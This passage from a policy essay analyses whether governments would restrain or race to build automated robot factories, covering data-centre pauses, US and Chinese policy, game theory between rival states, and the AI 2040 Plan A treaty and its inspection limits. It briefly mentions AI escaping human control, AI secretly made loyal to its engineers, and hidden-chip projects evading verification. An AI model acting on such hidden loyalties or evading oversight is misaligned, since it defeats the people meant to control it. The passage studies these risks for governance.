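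Construction kept growing despite the cancellations. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) uses satellite images to track building sites. Developers started building 38 gigawatts of data center capacity in the latest 12 months, twice as much as in the previous 12 months. Starts fell 28 per cent from a record spring to the third quarter of 2026, but October was the second-busiest month yet. About 58 gigawatts were under construction, nearly as much as the 65 gigawatts already operating.

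Many limits on data centres applied in places where they had little effect on total construction. On 14 July 2026, New York imposed the first statewide pause, a one-year halt to state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. It affects a queue of nearly 12 gigawatts (Linklaters, 2026), but the state had hardly any data centres that large to begin with (Izaguirre, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, 2026). The legislatures of Maine and Vermont also passed pauses, but their governors vetoed them. Although a wave of local pauses began in Georgia in 2025 (Route Fifty, *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds*, 2026), the Atlanta area still had nearly 2.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity under construction in the first half of 2026, more than any other American market.

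Texas is a better test because it has so many planned projects. Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections on 3 August 2026 and environmental permits on 21 September. In October, campaigners noticed that the state was still approving some construction permits, and the regulator had to shut down its automated filing system and ask for applications on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The permit pause lasted eight weeks. By 16 November the regulator was issuing permits again, and SpaceX soon received one for a $24 billion project. The pause on grid connections was apparently still in force in late November. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a new pause on permits.

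Rystad Energy estimates that if the pauses on permits continued for another year, the United States would have about 170 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177. At the rate of building Rystad expects by then, the 7-gigawatt difference would take less than four months to build. The effect is small because only 16 per cent of the planned capacity that Rystad expects to be built still needs approval. Ordinary construction delays hold back far more capacity. A pause may also overlap with the wait for a utility connection, which typically takes one to two years according to more than half of the industry professionals in a survey summarised in UA.News' *US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026* (2026). A one-year pause might therefore delay some projects by much less than a year.

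These figures are for short pauses, and a permanent cap in several large states would have a much larger effect. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause, and Cleanview calculates that these states hold 41 per cent of planned capacity.

Robot factories with far larger profits could pay more to overcome opposition. In Orange County, Florida, commissioners approved a 12-month pause on 1 December 2026 but kept a clause that lets them waive it. Kelly Martinez Semrad, who proposed the pause, told Central Florida Public Media (*How an Orange County commissioner ended up voting against her own data*, 2026) that she feared the clause because counties short of cash would look for quick money. Florida voters had just cut homeowners' property taxes. A county that taxed a $24 billion site at 1 per cent a year would collect $240 million each year, and a factory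 that earned back its cost within a year could afford to offer much more.

Larger profits would not always overcome government opposition, though. Amazon, one of the richest companies in the world, dropped plans for four data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, after county officials objected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*. But Amazon could easily build elsewhere, and companies would fight harder if most places had similar limits.

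### Automation clauses in port contracts

Dockworkers have limited automation without a law. In October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike for three days at ports from Maine to Texas. The six-year contract they ratified in February 2025 bans fully automated equipment and lets employers add semi-automated cranes only if jobs are protected.

The clause has probably cost the employers little so far. Automated terminals elsewhere have reduced labour costs but have not consistently moved containers faster. If a robot could pay for itself within months, employers would have much more reason to resist such a clause, or to pay the workers to give it up. In 1960, West Coast employers offered dockworkers guaranteed earnings and early retirement in return for the freedom to mechanise. Los Angeles and Long Beach now have several highly automated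 terminals.

The union could win its terms because the ports could not run without its members. A new factory that used only robots would have no workers who could strike. Unions could still put pressure on it through the people who built it, supplied it or carried its goods, but only until machines did those jobs too.

### The slowing of nuclear construction

American reactors finished in the early 1970s usually took five or six years to build, while those finished in the late 1980s took more than ten. Safety rules multiplied, especially after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and builders had to alter plants that were half finished. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. The two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost.

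Regulation was only part of what hurt the nuclear industry. The newsletter Faster, Please! argues that economics did as much damage as the loss of public support. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after 1973, and high interest rates made long projects expensive. France, whose government was determined to replace imported oil, built more than 50 reactors in the same decades.

Delay hurt reactors badly because their profits were thin. Suppose a company builds a plant entirely with money borrowed at 10 per cent interest, then has to wait five years to open it. Interest over those five years raises the cost by 61 per cent. A reactor that would have earned 10 per cent a year on its original cost now earns about 6 per cent, which does not cover the interest. A robot factory that would have earned back its cost in a year would need 19 months of operation instead, and its owner would still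 want to build it. Nuclear power is therefore good evidence that delay can stop an industry with ordinary profits, but weak evidence that it could stop one that can repay its investors so quickly.

### Rules for driverless vehicles

California requires companies to get permits before they run driverless cars. In August 2023 the state let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and later that month the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo's service meanwhile grew from about 10,000 rides a week in mid-2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, across several cities, doubling about every five months.

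The permit system removed a company that had a serious accident and let its competitor expand. Safety rules are supposed to work this way, but they therefore restrain an industry less as its machines improve. A government that feared unemployment would need a different kind of rule. California's legislature voted in 2023 and again in 2024 to require a trained person in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills.

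As of 2025, federal law also capped sales at 2,500 vehicles a year for a manufacturer using an exemption from standards written for cars with human drivers. Waymo avoided the cap by using cars that still had steering wheels and pedals. Robot makers would have just as much reason to redesign their robots to fall outside a legal definition, so a cap on electricity would be harder to avoid than a cap on "humanoid robots".

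### Whether regulation could prevent explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, think AI regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year. They expect limits on AI to work more like nuclear arms control than nuclear power regulation. Arms control has had some success, but several countries have built nuclear weapons anyway because the military advantage was so large. AI would offer both a military advantage and an enormous increase in wealth.

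They also doubt that governments could enforce limits for decades, because training AI to a given level of performance takes less and less computing. They cite estimates that the amount needed halves every 9 to 16 months, so after five years a developer would need between a thirteenth and a hundredth as much. A rule that applied only to the largest computers would miss more and more systems, and governments would need ever closer surveillance to keep up.

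Factories are easier to regulate than software because they are large, stay in one place and need a lot of power. Cleanview can already count data centres from space. A government that could not stop people from copying an AI model might still be able to stop them from building a steel mill. Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument therefore applies much less to the industrial explosion than to AI development, although the argument from incentives applies to both.

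Erdil and Besiroglu's main historical example is England, which from the 1780s to the 1840s banned the export of certain machines and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints, and the government eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that a country cannot easily keep a valuable technology from others. But England was trying to protect its own industry, so the example does not show whether a government could restrain factories at home. They acknowledge that there are few historical examples of governments regulating a technology that could raise output tenfold, and accept that large, visible failures of AI could frighten people into adopting stricter rules.

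Governments might keep growth below 30 per cent by delaying the use of new capital, without banning anything. The lag formula implies that an economy that could otherwise grow at 0.8 a year would fall below that threshold if all new capital sat idle for a little over four years. High-voltage power lines in the United States already take longer than that to build. Most factories don't take that long, and firms could avoid much of the idle time by applying for permits early. Every large economy would also have to impose similar delays, because a single one without them could soon produce most of the world's output.

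## Why governments might speed the expansion up

Governments usually compete for factories by offering investors land, tax breaks and new roads. They would have even more reason to compete for factories that could build more factories.

### What fast growth could pay for

Binder thinks everyone could live as well as a wealthy American within about a decade of full automation. This would require more than ten times today's physical output. He calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, as would the supply of goods and services to people. Once the economy had the right mix of industries, output would rise tenfold in five and a half years at that pace, compared with 78 years at 3 per cent annual growth.

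People would have to consume less at first, but not for long. Americans consume about four-fifths of output now, so reinvesting half would cut their consumption by three-eighths. If output then doubled every 20 months, consumption would return to its old level in 14 months.

Housing would get cheaper because robots could build homes and make the materials. If construction accounts for 60 per cent of the price of a house and robots cut construction costs by three-quarters, the price falls by 45 per cent. The saving would be smaller in cities such as San Francisco, where most of the price is land, unless the government also allowed more homes on each plot.

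Robots could make drugs and scanners, build hospitals and do much of the nursing. Nearly 5 million children under five die each year, mostly from causes that doctors already know how to prevent or treat, so delay could lead to many more deaths. But more output would not automatically save these children. The world's farms already grow enough food for everyone, yet hundreds of millions of people go hungry because they are too poor to buy it or live in a war zone.

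Growth could also pay for helping people who lost their jobs. If the economy doubled every two years and the government took a fifth of output throughout, the government would have 32 times as much to spend after a decade. But it would need to tax the machines or their owners. The American federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes, and this revenue would shrink if robots pushed down wages.

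These benefits are a strong reason to allow growth but a weaker reason to allow the fastest possible growth. An economy that doubled every year would reach ten times its size in just over three years, while one that doubled every five years would take about 17 years. That is a long extra wait for someone who is poor or ill, but a government might accept it if waiting made a catastrophe much less likely. Governments have less room to compromise on security, because how much industry a country needs for its defence depends on how much its rivals have.

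### The argument that someone will always say yes

Binder's argument that governments could not hold out for long has four steps:

1. An automated economy could be built almost anywhere, so production can move to places that allow it.
2. Those places become far richer.
3. Wealth brings military power, so places that refuse become vulnerable.
4. Some government will therefore allow the factories, and others will have to follow.

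He adds that even if the United States and China both stopped, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI.

Production can move most easily within a country, where a company refused by one state can build in another. Moving abroad would be harder at first. A country starting from nothing would have to buy robots, advanced chips and power equipment, which only a few countries make. Their governments could refuse to sell, but they would lose this power once a country had a complete set of machines that could copy itself. Such a country would also need plenty of energy. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* finds that energy is the tightest bottleneck of any industry with current technology.

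The wealth might leave the country where the factories were. If foreign investors owned factories that earned $1 trillion a year in profit, a host country that taxed profits at 15 per cent would collect $150 billion, but it would collect almost nothing if it had offered a ten-year tax holiday to attract them. Fully automated factories would not pay local wages either, as ordinary factories do. Still, even a low tax rate would raise a lot of money from an industry that kept doubling.

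Wealth does not always bring power either. In 1990 Kuwait was one of the richest countries per person, and Iraq overran it in two days. Turning wealth into power takes time, and a small country with valuable factories could be a tempting target until it had built enough weapons. Over decades, though, history supports Binder. In 1877 Chinese officials bought the country's first railway, which British merchants had built near Shanghai, and tore it up. Japan industrialised much faster and defeated China in 1895, when China had only a few hundred kilometres of track. The Chinese government then borrowed heavily to build railways. The two countries differed in many ways besides railways, but this is a clear case of a government restraining a technology until a rival's strength led it to change course.

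The last step depends on how many governments have a real choice. If 190 governments each had a 97 per cent chance of refusing and decided independently, the chance of all refusing would be about 0.3 per cent. If only five countries could get the machines, that chance would be 86 per cent. Real decisions would not be independent, because each acceptance would put pressure on the others. But a small country would take time to become a threat. One with a thousandth of the world's industry would need to double it every year for ten years to match the world's current total. Binder is therefore probably right that some government would accept eventually, but larger countries might have years to respond.

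A government can allow the factories without dropping its safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the belief that a country must remove such rules to win the AI race. He argues that any lead would be too short to justify the danger, since the performance gap between American and Chinese AI shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. This argument applies better to software than to factories, which take much longer to copy. He also argues that good rules can help innovation, citing a study in which financial start-ups raised 15 per cent more money after joining regulatory "sandboxes". But these usually relax some rules while regulators watch, so the study supports supervised exemptions rather than strict regulation.

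### When rivalry makes expansion the best choice

Suppose two governments, A and B, each decide whether to restrain automated factories or let them expand. If both restrain, each scores 0. The other scores depend on four quantities:

- A government that expands gains n, which is the wealth it gets minus the harm to its own country.
- Its expansion also does 3 points of harm to the other country, for example through pollution or a greater risk that AI escapes human control.
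- If only one government expands, it gains 2 more points from being ahead.
- The government left behind loses 4 points. This is more than the leader gains, because falling behind could cost a country its independence.

With n = 1, the scores are:

| | B restrains | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A 0, B 0 | A −7, B 3 |
| **A expands** | A 3, B −7 | A −2, B −2 |

If B restrains, A scores 3 by expanding and 0 by restraining. If B expands, A scores −2 by expanding and −7 by restraining. A therefore does better by expanding whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both expand and score −2, although each would have scored 0 if both had restrained, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

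Other values of n give different results:

| Value of n | Best choice if the rival restrains | Best choice if the rival expands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | Expand | Expand | Both expand, and both are better off than under restraint |
| Between −2 and 3 | Expand | Expand | Both expand, and both are worse off than under restraint |
| Between −4 and −2 | Restrain | Expand | Both restrain or both expand, depending on what each expects of the other |
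| Below −4 | Restrain | Restrain | Both restrain |

Mutual restraint is stable when n is below −2, meaning a government expects the harm at home to outweigh both the wealth and the advantage of being ahead. Restraint is fragile when n is between −4 and −2, because a false report that the rival had started building could lead both governments to expand.

The two governments may also disagree about the danger, and one optimistic government is enough to start a race the other doesn't want. If A estimates n at −3 and B estimates it at 1, B expands whatever A does, and A then expands too to avoid falling behind.

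If other countries could copy the leader quickly, being ahead or behind would matter less. If it did not matter at all, governments would restrain expansion whenever n was negative. But if n were between 0 and 3, both governments would still expand and end up worse off, because neither would count the harm its expansion does to the other.

Restraint can also last in a prisoner's dilemma if governments can respond to each other. Suppose the scores in the first table are yearly and the governments care about the next ten years. A government that breaks its restraint gets 3 a year until its rival notices and expands too. Both then get −2 a year. Breaking restraint benefits the first government only if the rival takes more than four years to respond. With automated factories, the rival would have to respond much sooner, because a country that started a year early could be twice as large by the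 time its rival began.

Rivals would also compete by saving more of their output. *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, by Binder, compares two economies that start out equal. After two years, the one that saves everything produces about twice as much as the one that saves half. If it then starts consuming half its output too, its people's total consumption since the start catches up with the other country's in another 11 months. Two years of extreme saving would therefore reduce people's total consumption little in the long run, provided they could live on the output of the old economy in the meantime.

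### Special economic zones

A special economic zone lets a government speed up building in one area without changing the rules everywhere. China created its first four in 1980. In Shenzhen, then a mostly rural area on the border with Hong Kong, foreign firms paid a 15 per cent tax on profits, about half the rate elsewhere in China, and could import machinery and materials for export production duty-free. Employers could hire people on contracts and dismiss them, at a time when state firms generally offered jobs for life. In 1987 the city auctioned the right to use a piece of land, several months before China changed its constitution to allow such sales.

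By official figures, Shenzhen's economy grew by 58 per cent a year from 1980 to 1984, doubling about every 18 months. Over the whole period from 1980 to 2019, it grew by 20.7 per cent a year, doubling about every three years and eight months. Its early growth was nearly as fast as Binder's estimates for an automated economy, but Shenzhen was tiny in 1980 and brought in workers, money and machines from elsewhere. Its population rose from about 300,000 to more than 17 million. A robot zone could also grow quickly at first by buying machines from outside, but the world as a whole could not grow this way.

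Favourable rules alone did not ensure rapid growth. From 1980 to 1984, the Zhuhai zone grew by 32 per cent a year, Xiamen by 13 per cent and Shantou by only 9 per cent, slightly below the national average. Shenzhen's great advantage was being next to Hong Kong, which had investors, experienced managers and a busy port.

A zone for automated factories, like those in AI 2027, would need different advantages, mainly electricity, land and quick approval, because labour law would matter little. A zone might win over voters who did not want robot factories near their homes. A cautious government could limit the zone's electricity supply and study the machines there before allowing them elsewhere.

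### Emergency powers, public purchasing and subsidies

Governments already have powers to expand industry quickly in an emergency. The American Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president put defence orders ahead of other orders and pay companies to increase production. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, notes that the act seems to allow fairly heavy-handed government control of the economy.

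On 20 April 2026, President Donald Trump used the Defense Production Act to support coal, oil, gas, the electricity grid and other large energy projects. The Energy Department can now lend to companies, share their costs or promise to buy their products. Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action* explains that Trump also waived the usual conditions, including notifying Congress and showing that the spending is cost-effective. Factories that make gas turbines and transformers may qualify for this support, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes wartime powers to fund new energy projects* (2026). This matters for automated industry because power equipment is already scarce. The government has also used the Act to let munitions makers cooperate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid, according to Defense Daily's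 *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*.

Governments do not always spend emergency money where it would speed up growth most. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to subsidise favoured industries under the act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) gives the recent example of a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

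Governments can help an industry by buying its products before it has many private customers. In 1962 the US government bought all the integrated circuits American firms made, at about $50 each. By 1968 the average price had fallen to about $2.33, and the military bought little more than a third of the circuits. An army that ordered 100,000 robots could similarly give makers of robot gears the confidence to build new plants.

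Robots that could pay for themselves within weeks would need no subsidy, however. Public money would be more useful earlier, when profits were still uncertain, or for chip factories and power stations that take years to build.

Once investors were eager, shortening delays would probably matter more than adding money. Suppose outsiders invest 1 per cent of the old economy's output in an automated sector that grows at 0.6 a year. By Binder's formula for the changeover, raising that investment to 2 per cent would bring forward the first doubling of total output by just over a year. By contrast, in an economy that could grow at 0.8 a year without delays, cutting the wait before new capital starts work from two years to six months would raise growth over ten years from 43-fold to about 380-fold. Faster permits would achieve only part of that gain, because companies would still need time to build.

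### American policy in late 2026

The Trump administration accepts the competition argument for AI. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrial countries pulled far ahead of the rest.

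Rivalry with China has already delayed a US order on AI security. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump called off the signing in May 2026, saying he did not want a "blocker" to America's lead over China. He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, but both versions ruled out compulsory licences for AI models.

The main official document on robots is the White House's proclamation of 28 October 2026, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components*. In it, Trump accepts the Commerce Department's finding that America's dependence on imported robots and machinery threatens national security. One of his reasons is that automated manufacturing helps arms makers raise output in wartime, according to The Hans India's *Trump orders talks on machinery imports*.

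American production of this equipment was worth about $86 billion in 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026). That is about 2 per cent of the $3.9 trillion a year that investors put into the automated sector in Binder's example. Not all of that money would buy machinery, but the industry would still have to grow a great deal.

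The proclamation does little yet to close the gap. It orders trade talks, with a report due within 180 days, but Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) notes that the proclamation imposes no new tariffs or quotas. Trump may later create a programme to encourage investment in American production. The Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026) adds that the Pentagon already lends to makers of robots and machinery, and that members of Congress from both parties have proposed a National Robotics Commission.

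Other policies make foreign machines harder to get. Mintz explains that the July 2026 ban on new models of foreign humanoids and other mobile robots depends on where a robot is made, regardless of who makes it. Since September, the Pentagon has granted exemptions based partly on a company's commitment to manufacture in America.

Tariffs also make imported machinery more expensive. Fixed industrial machinery made largely of steel, aluminium or copper carries a temporarily reduced duty of 15 per cent, according to the White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*. Buyers who pay the whole duty get 13 per cent fewer machines for the same budget than they would without the duty. Zawya's *Trump lowers tariffs on some steel, aluminum derivative products* (2026) reports that in June the government cut the duty on some other equipment from 25 to 15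 per cent until the end of 2027 to encourage investment.

Policy on power supply is similarly mixed. The Energy Department is using Defense Production Act money to get more out of the existing grid, according to Boudreau (2026), in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*. But in August Trump authorized the department to block purchases of foreign transformers, batteries and other grid equipment that it considers a security risk. The department must publish detailed rules by 24 December, according to The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Regarding Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026).

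Importing machines would be the quickest way for the United States to start an industrial explosion, since it makes so few itself. These policies suggest that the government cares more about having factories it controls than about building as many as possible quickly. If the United States and China both put security first, each might expand more slowly than it could, even without an agreement to restrain growth.

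### Chinese policy

China has planned for a large robot industry for years. In November 2023 its industry ministry issued guidelines calling for mass production of humanoid robots by 2025 and a secure supply chain for them by 2027. In March 2025 the government announced a state-backed venture fund for AI, robotics and other advanced technology, which it expected to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, published in October 2025, name "embodied AI" (AI that controls robots and other machines) as a future source of growth.

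Chinese officials are wary of having too many robot companies. In November 2025 the state planning agency warned that more than 150 companies were making humanoids, many of them very similar, and that the industry risked a bubble.

China's greatest advantage may be in electricity supply, which grows more slowly than robot production in Binder's model of the changeover. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. In 2024 it added 277 gigawatts of solar capacity and about 80 gigawatts of wind, while the United States added about 49 gigawatts of large power plants of all kinds. The gap in added output is smaller than these capacity figures suggest, because solar panels produce nothing at night. Even so, China's experience of building on this scale would give it a head start in powering automated factories.

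### Whether authoritarian states would have an advantage

On Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could become the dominant industrial power even if another country reached AGI first. It could overrule residents who objected to a nearby factory, seize land and make its people save more. China already saves more than 40 per cent of its national income, compared with less than 20 per cent in the United States.

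The lag formula shows roughly how much a country could gain from faster approval. Suppose two countries could each grow at 0.8 a year without delays, but new capital sits idle for two years in the democracy and only six months in the autocracy. The democracy then grows at 0.38 a year and the autocracy at 0.59. If the democracy got AGI two years earlier and both began with industries of the same size, the autocracy would overtake it about three and a half years after starting. The claim is therefore plausible if the difference in delays stays this large.

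Democracies can act fast when they feel threatened. After Russia cut gas supplies to Germany in 2022, the German parliament waived environmental assessments for some gas import terminals, and the first was ready in about 200 days. In the Second World War, the United States outproduced both Germany and Japan. A democracy that saw a rival's factories doubling every year might also waive rules and build quickly, though perhaps only after losing a year or two.

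The Soviet Union is a common example of how forced saving fails, but it is weaker evidence that forced saving would fail in an automated autocracy than it first appears. Soviet industry grew very fast from the 1930s to the 1950s, then slowed even though the government kept investing heavily. One explanation is that it kept adding machines without enough new workers to use them, a limit that robots would remove.

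Bad information could be a more lasting problem. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials exaggerated harvests to please their superiors, so the state took grain that villages needed to survive. Tens of millions of people died. Villagers also made large amounts of useless steel in backyard furnaces. AI could help by checking factories and fields with its own sensors, but only if the ruler wanted accurate reports and officials could not tamper with the system.

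Planners would also need to know what people want. A reader of the Forethought podcast's web page pointed out that AI might calculate the cost of a chair better than any market but still not know how much someone would pay for it. This would matter less while most factories made equipment for other factories, and more once people expected goods for themselves.

Some autocrats might also hold the factories back. They might fear unrest among people who lost their jobs, or distrust business owners who were becoming powerful. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted a record share sale by the financial company Ant Group, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised them. Investors who fear such treatment may build elsewhere.

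Loyal AI could make autocrats more confident. *Liberalism forever*, a Forethought podcast episode, discusses how AI officials and soldiers could mean a ruler no longer had to keep human supporters happy. The ruler could then ignore both unrest and rival elites. But if the engineers who trained the AI had secretly made it loyal to themselves, every new factory would add to their power instead of the ruler's.

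## Whether states could restrain one another

Two governments in a prisoner's dilemma would both be better off if each could be sure the other would hold back. An agreement could give them that assurance, but only if it limited the right things and each side could catch the other cheating.

### What an agreement could limit

Governments could agree to limit how capable AI becomes, how fast industry grows, or how many weapons they make. A treaty on AI might ban systems above a certain level of ability but let companies build as many robots as they liked. A treaty on industry might cap the number of robots or the supply of electricity. A treaty on weapons might cap drones and missiles but let countries keep building factories that could make them.

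A treaty that limited only weapons would protect each side less every year as industry grew. Suppose two countries each produce 100 units of industrial output a year, and a treaty lets each make 2 units of weapons a year. After five years of annual doubling, each produces 3,200 units. If one left the treaty and switched a tenth of its industry to arms, it would make 320 units of weapons a year, 160 times the old limit. Since robot factories can switch between civilian and military goods, the other country would have little time to respond.

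### The deal in AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), covers both AI and industry. It is a fictional scenario like AI 2027, but it describes what the project thinks governments should do, not what it expects them to do. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The project puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

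The agreement depends on controlling chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side could inspect. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and most existing chips are in enormous data centres, so *Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both countries would then raise the permitted level of AI together until the mid-2030s, when they would stop at roughly the level of the best human experts. Researchers would use the pause to work out how to make more capable systems safe.

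In the scenario, the two governments also limit industry, because equality in AI would not keep the peace if one country's factories grew much faster. If two equal economies grew by 150 and 100 per cent a year, the first would be nine times as large as the second after ten years. The governments confine AI-run industry to special economic zones that both can monitor. Monitoring would also make it harder to turn medical technology into biological weapons. In 2040, once governments trust AI enough, they let it block an unjustified nuclear launch.

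The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the scenario as limiting growth in the production of robots and computing power to fourfold a year. In the quoted terms, the scenario allows the United States 80 million robots in 2032, and a permit for each costs about $200,000. 80,000 Hours gives the growth limit as one doubling a year. Both limits may be right for different years. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quotes a supplement to the scenario in which the world's computing power grows about fivefold a year until 2033 and at most twofold a year after that.

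### Why industry still grows so fast

Even with these limits, output in Plan A grows by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, and world output rises roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, which means doubling every 16 months on average. That is almost as fast as in Binder's main estimate for an automated economy that has no legal limits and reinvests everything, where output doubles every 14 months.

The pause limits AI's capabilities but not the growth of factories. AI at the level of top experts could already run a mine or design a robot, which is enough for Binder's argument. To slow industry by limiting AI, governments would have to halt its development much earlier, before AI could replace engineers and machine operators.

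The cap on robots also leaves room for extensive automation. If each robot did the work of four people, as in Binder's model, 80 million robots could replace 320 million workers, about twice the American workforce. AI running on computers would take over most office work. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid jobs. Everyone would receive a citizens' dividend, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033, according to Astral Codex Ten.

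The cap might not restrain anything in its first years. In Binder's model, there are 20 million robots about four years after full automation, and reaching 80 million takes roughly two more years. So if AI could run every factory from 2030, American industry would not reach the 2032 limit until about 2036. The scenario evidently assumes faster growth, since companies in it pay so much for permits. With a $200,000 permit, Binder's $30,000 robot would take 46 weeks to pay for itself instead of six. The reviewer expects permits to cost more than that, which seems right unless robots have already pushed wages far below $30 an hour.

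### Objections to the plan

The same reviewer thinks the robot cap would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because no division of the permits is obviously fair. If countries received permits in proportion to the industrial robots they installed in 2025, China would get about ten times as many as the United States. It would get four times as many if permits were divided by population, and about two-thirds as many if they were divided by national income at market exchange rates. The governments would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The reviewer would leave the cap out of the main agreement and negotiate it a year or two later.

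Many critics doubt that China or the United States would sign a deal. Zvi Mowshowitz collects their arguments in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. One is that China would refuse to stay behind in AI while America would insist on staying ahead. *Plan A* answers that China is losing the AI race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion, a reader objected that a deal could make China richer and still weaken its leaders. Another participant replied that those leaders would be in greater danger if America got superintelligence first.

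China leads in robots, so an equal cap on them would take away its lead. A deal that also covered AI, where America leads, could be easier to reach because each country would give up a lead. But each government would then have to check the other's compliance on both technologies.

One commenter asked why governments that could agree to Plan A could not go further and dismantle the chip industry. The governments would destroy many of the existing AI chips, the chip factories and the most advanced lithography machines, and disperse the engineers. The commenter estimated that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years if the agreement collapsed, leaving time to negotiate another. One Plan A author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But the author worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world full of data centres, might gain a real advantage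 in a world without them.

The commenter answered that the secret project would still have to build robots and drones, which would be easy to notice in a world with few of either. The numbers support this. If eight advanced chips can run about 30 robots, as Carlsmith's central estimate implies, 100,000 hidden chips could run about 375,000, fewer than the number of industrial robots that factories installed in 2025. Hidden chips therefore could not support an industrial explosion for long, although a superintelligence might be dangerous without one.

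Other readers thought the scenario's factories grew too fast. When one asked about shortages of grid connections, power and chip factories, an author replied that such bottlenecks exist but are not severe enough to prevent the projected growth. Another reader, who had worked in industry, still expected robots to take longer, saying that even folding sheet metal is very hard for a robot to learn and that permits and logistics would slow new plants. If factories grow more slowly, the agreement on AI could still work, and governments would have more time to agree on robots.

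### What inspectors could see from outside

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that, under treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. International inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of plants and keep them under surveillance. This works partly because nuclear weapons need unusual materials that few plants handle. Robot factories use steel, motors and electricity, which every industrial country has in large amounts. Inspectors could more easily measure the size of a country's industry than track these inputs, because much of that industry is visible from satellites.

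| What to watch | What outsiders could learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Power and heat | How many power stations are running and which furnaces are hot | What the electricity is for |
| Mines | Roughly how much rock a country digs up | Scrap and stockpiled metal |
| Construction | Where new factories will open, months ahead | New machines inside old buildings |
| Shipping | Imports of ore, fuel and machinery | Goods that never cross a border |
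| A robot factory's next product | Almost nothing | New programs, tools and orders |

A country could not hide a large expansion. Solar farms supplying another 100 gigawatts of continuous power, about a fifth of what the United States uses, would cover roughly 10,000 square kilometres, about the area of Lebanon. Every extra million tonnes of copper a year would require digging up 200 million tonnes of ore at today's grade.

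Outsiders would find it much harder to tell what factories were going to make than to count them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. Both then put more warheads on each missile, and satellites could not detect the change. A treaty that capped the number of factories would similarly leave each side free to change what its factories made.

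Checking compliance with limits on automated factories would require people or instruments inside them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods a country can use alone from those that need special hardware or access for inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists two general difficulties: openness can harm security, and it is hard to prove that something is not happening. An inspector who saw enough of a factory to rule out drone production might also learn how it made its best robots and where to bomb it.

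Inspectors could partly get around this by tracking chips to estimate how many robots a country could run. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). If every 30 robots needed eight chips, 80 million robots would need about 21 million. The method would fail if robots needed so little computing that ordinary chips were good enough.

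Fast industrial growth could also undermine the limits on AI. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* warns that if factories made many more consumer devices, someone might gather enough of them unnoticed for a secret AI project. Plan A suggests capping that production too, or redesigning the chips so nobody could train AI on them, if output seemed likely to roughly double from its present level.

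### How much warning inspectors would have

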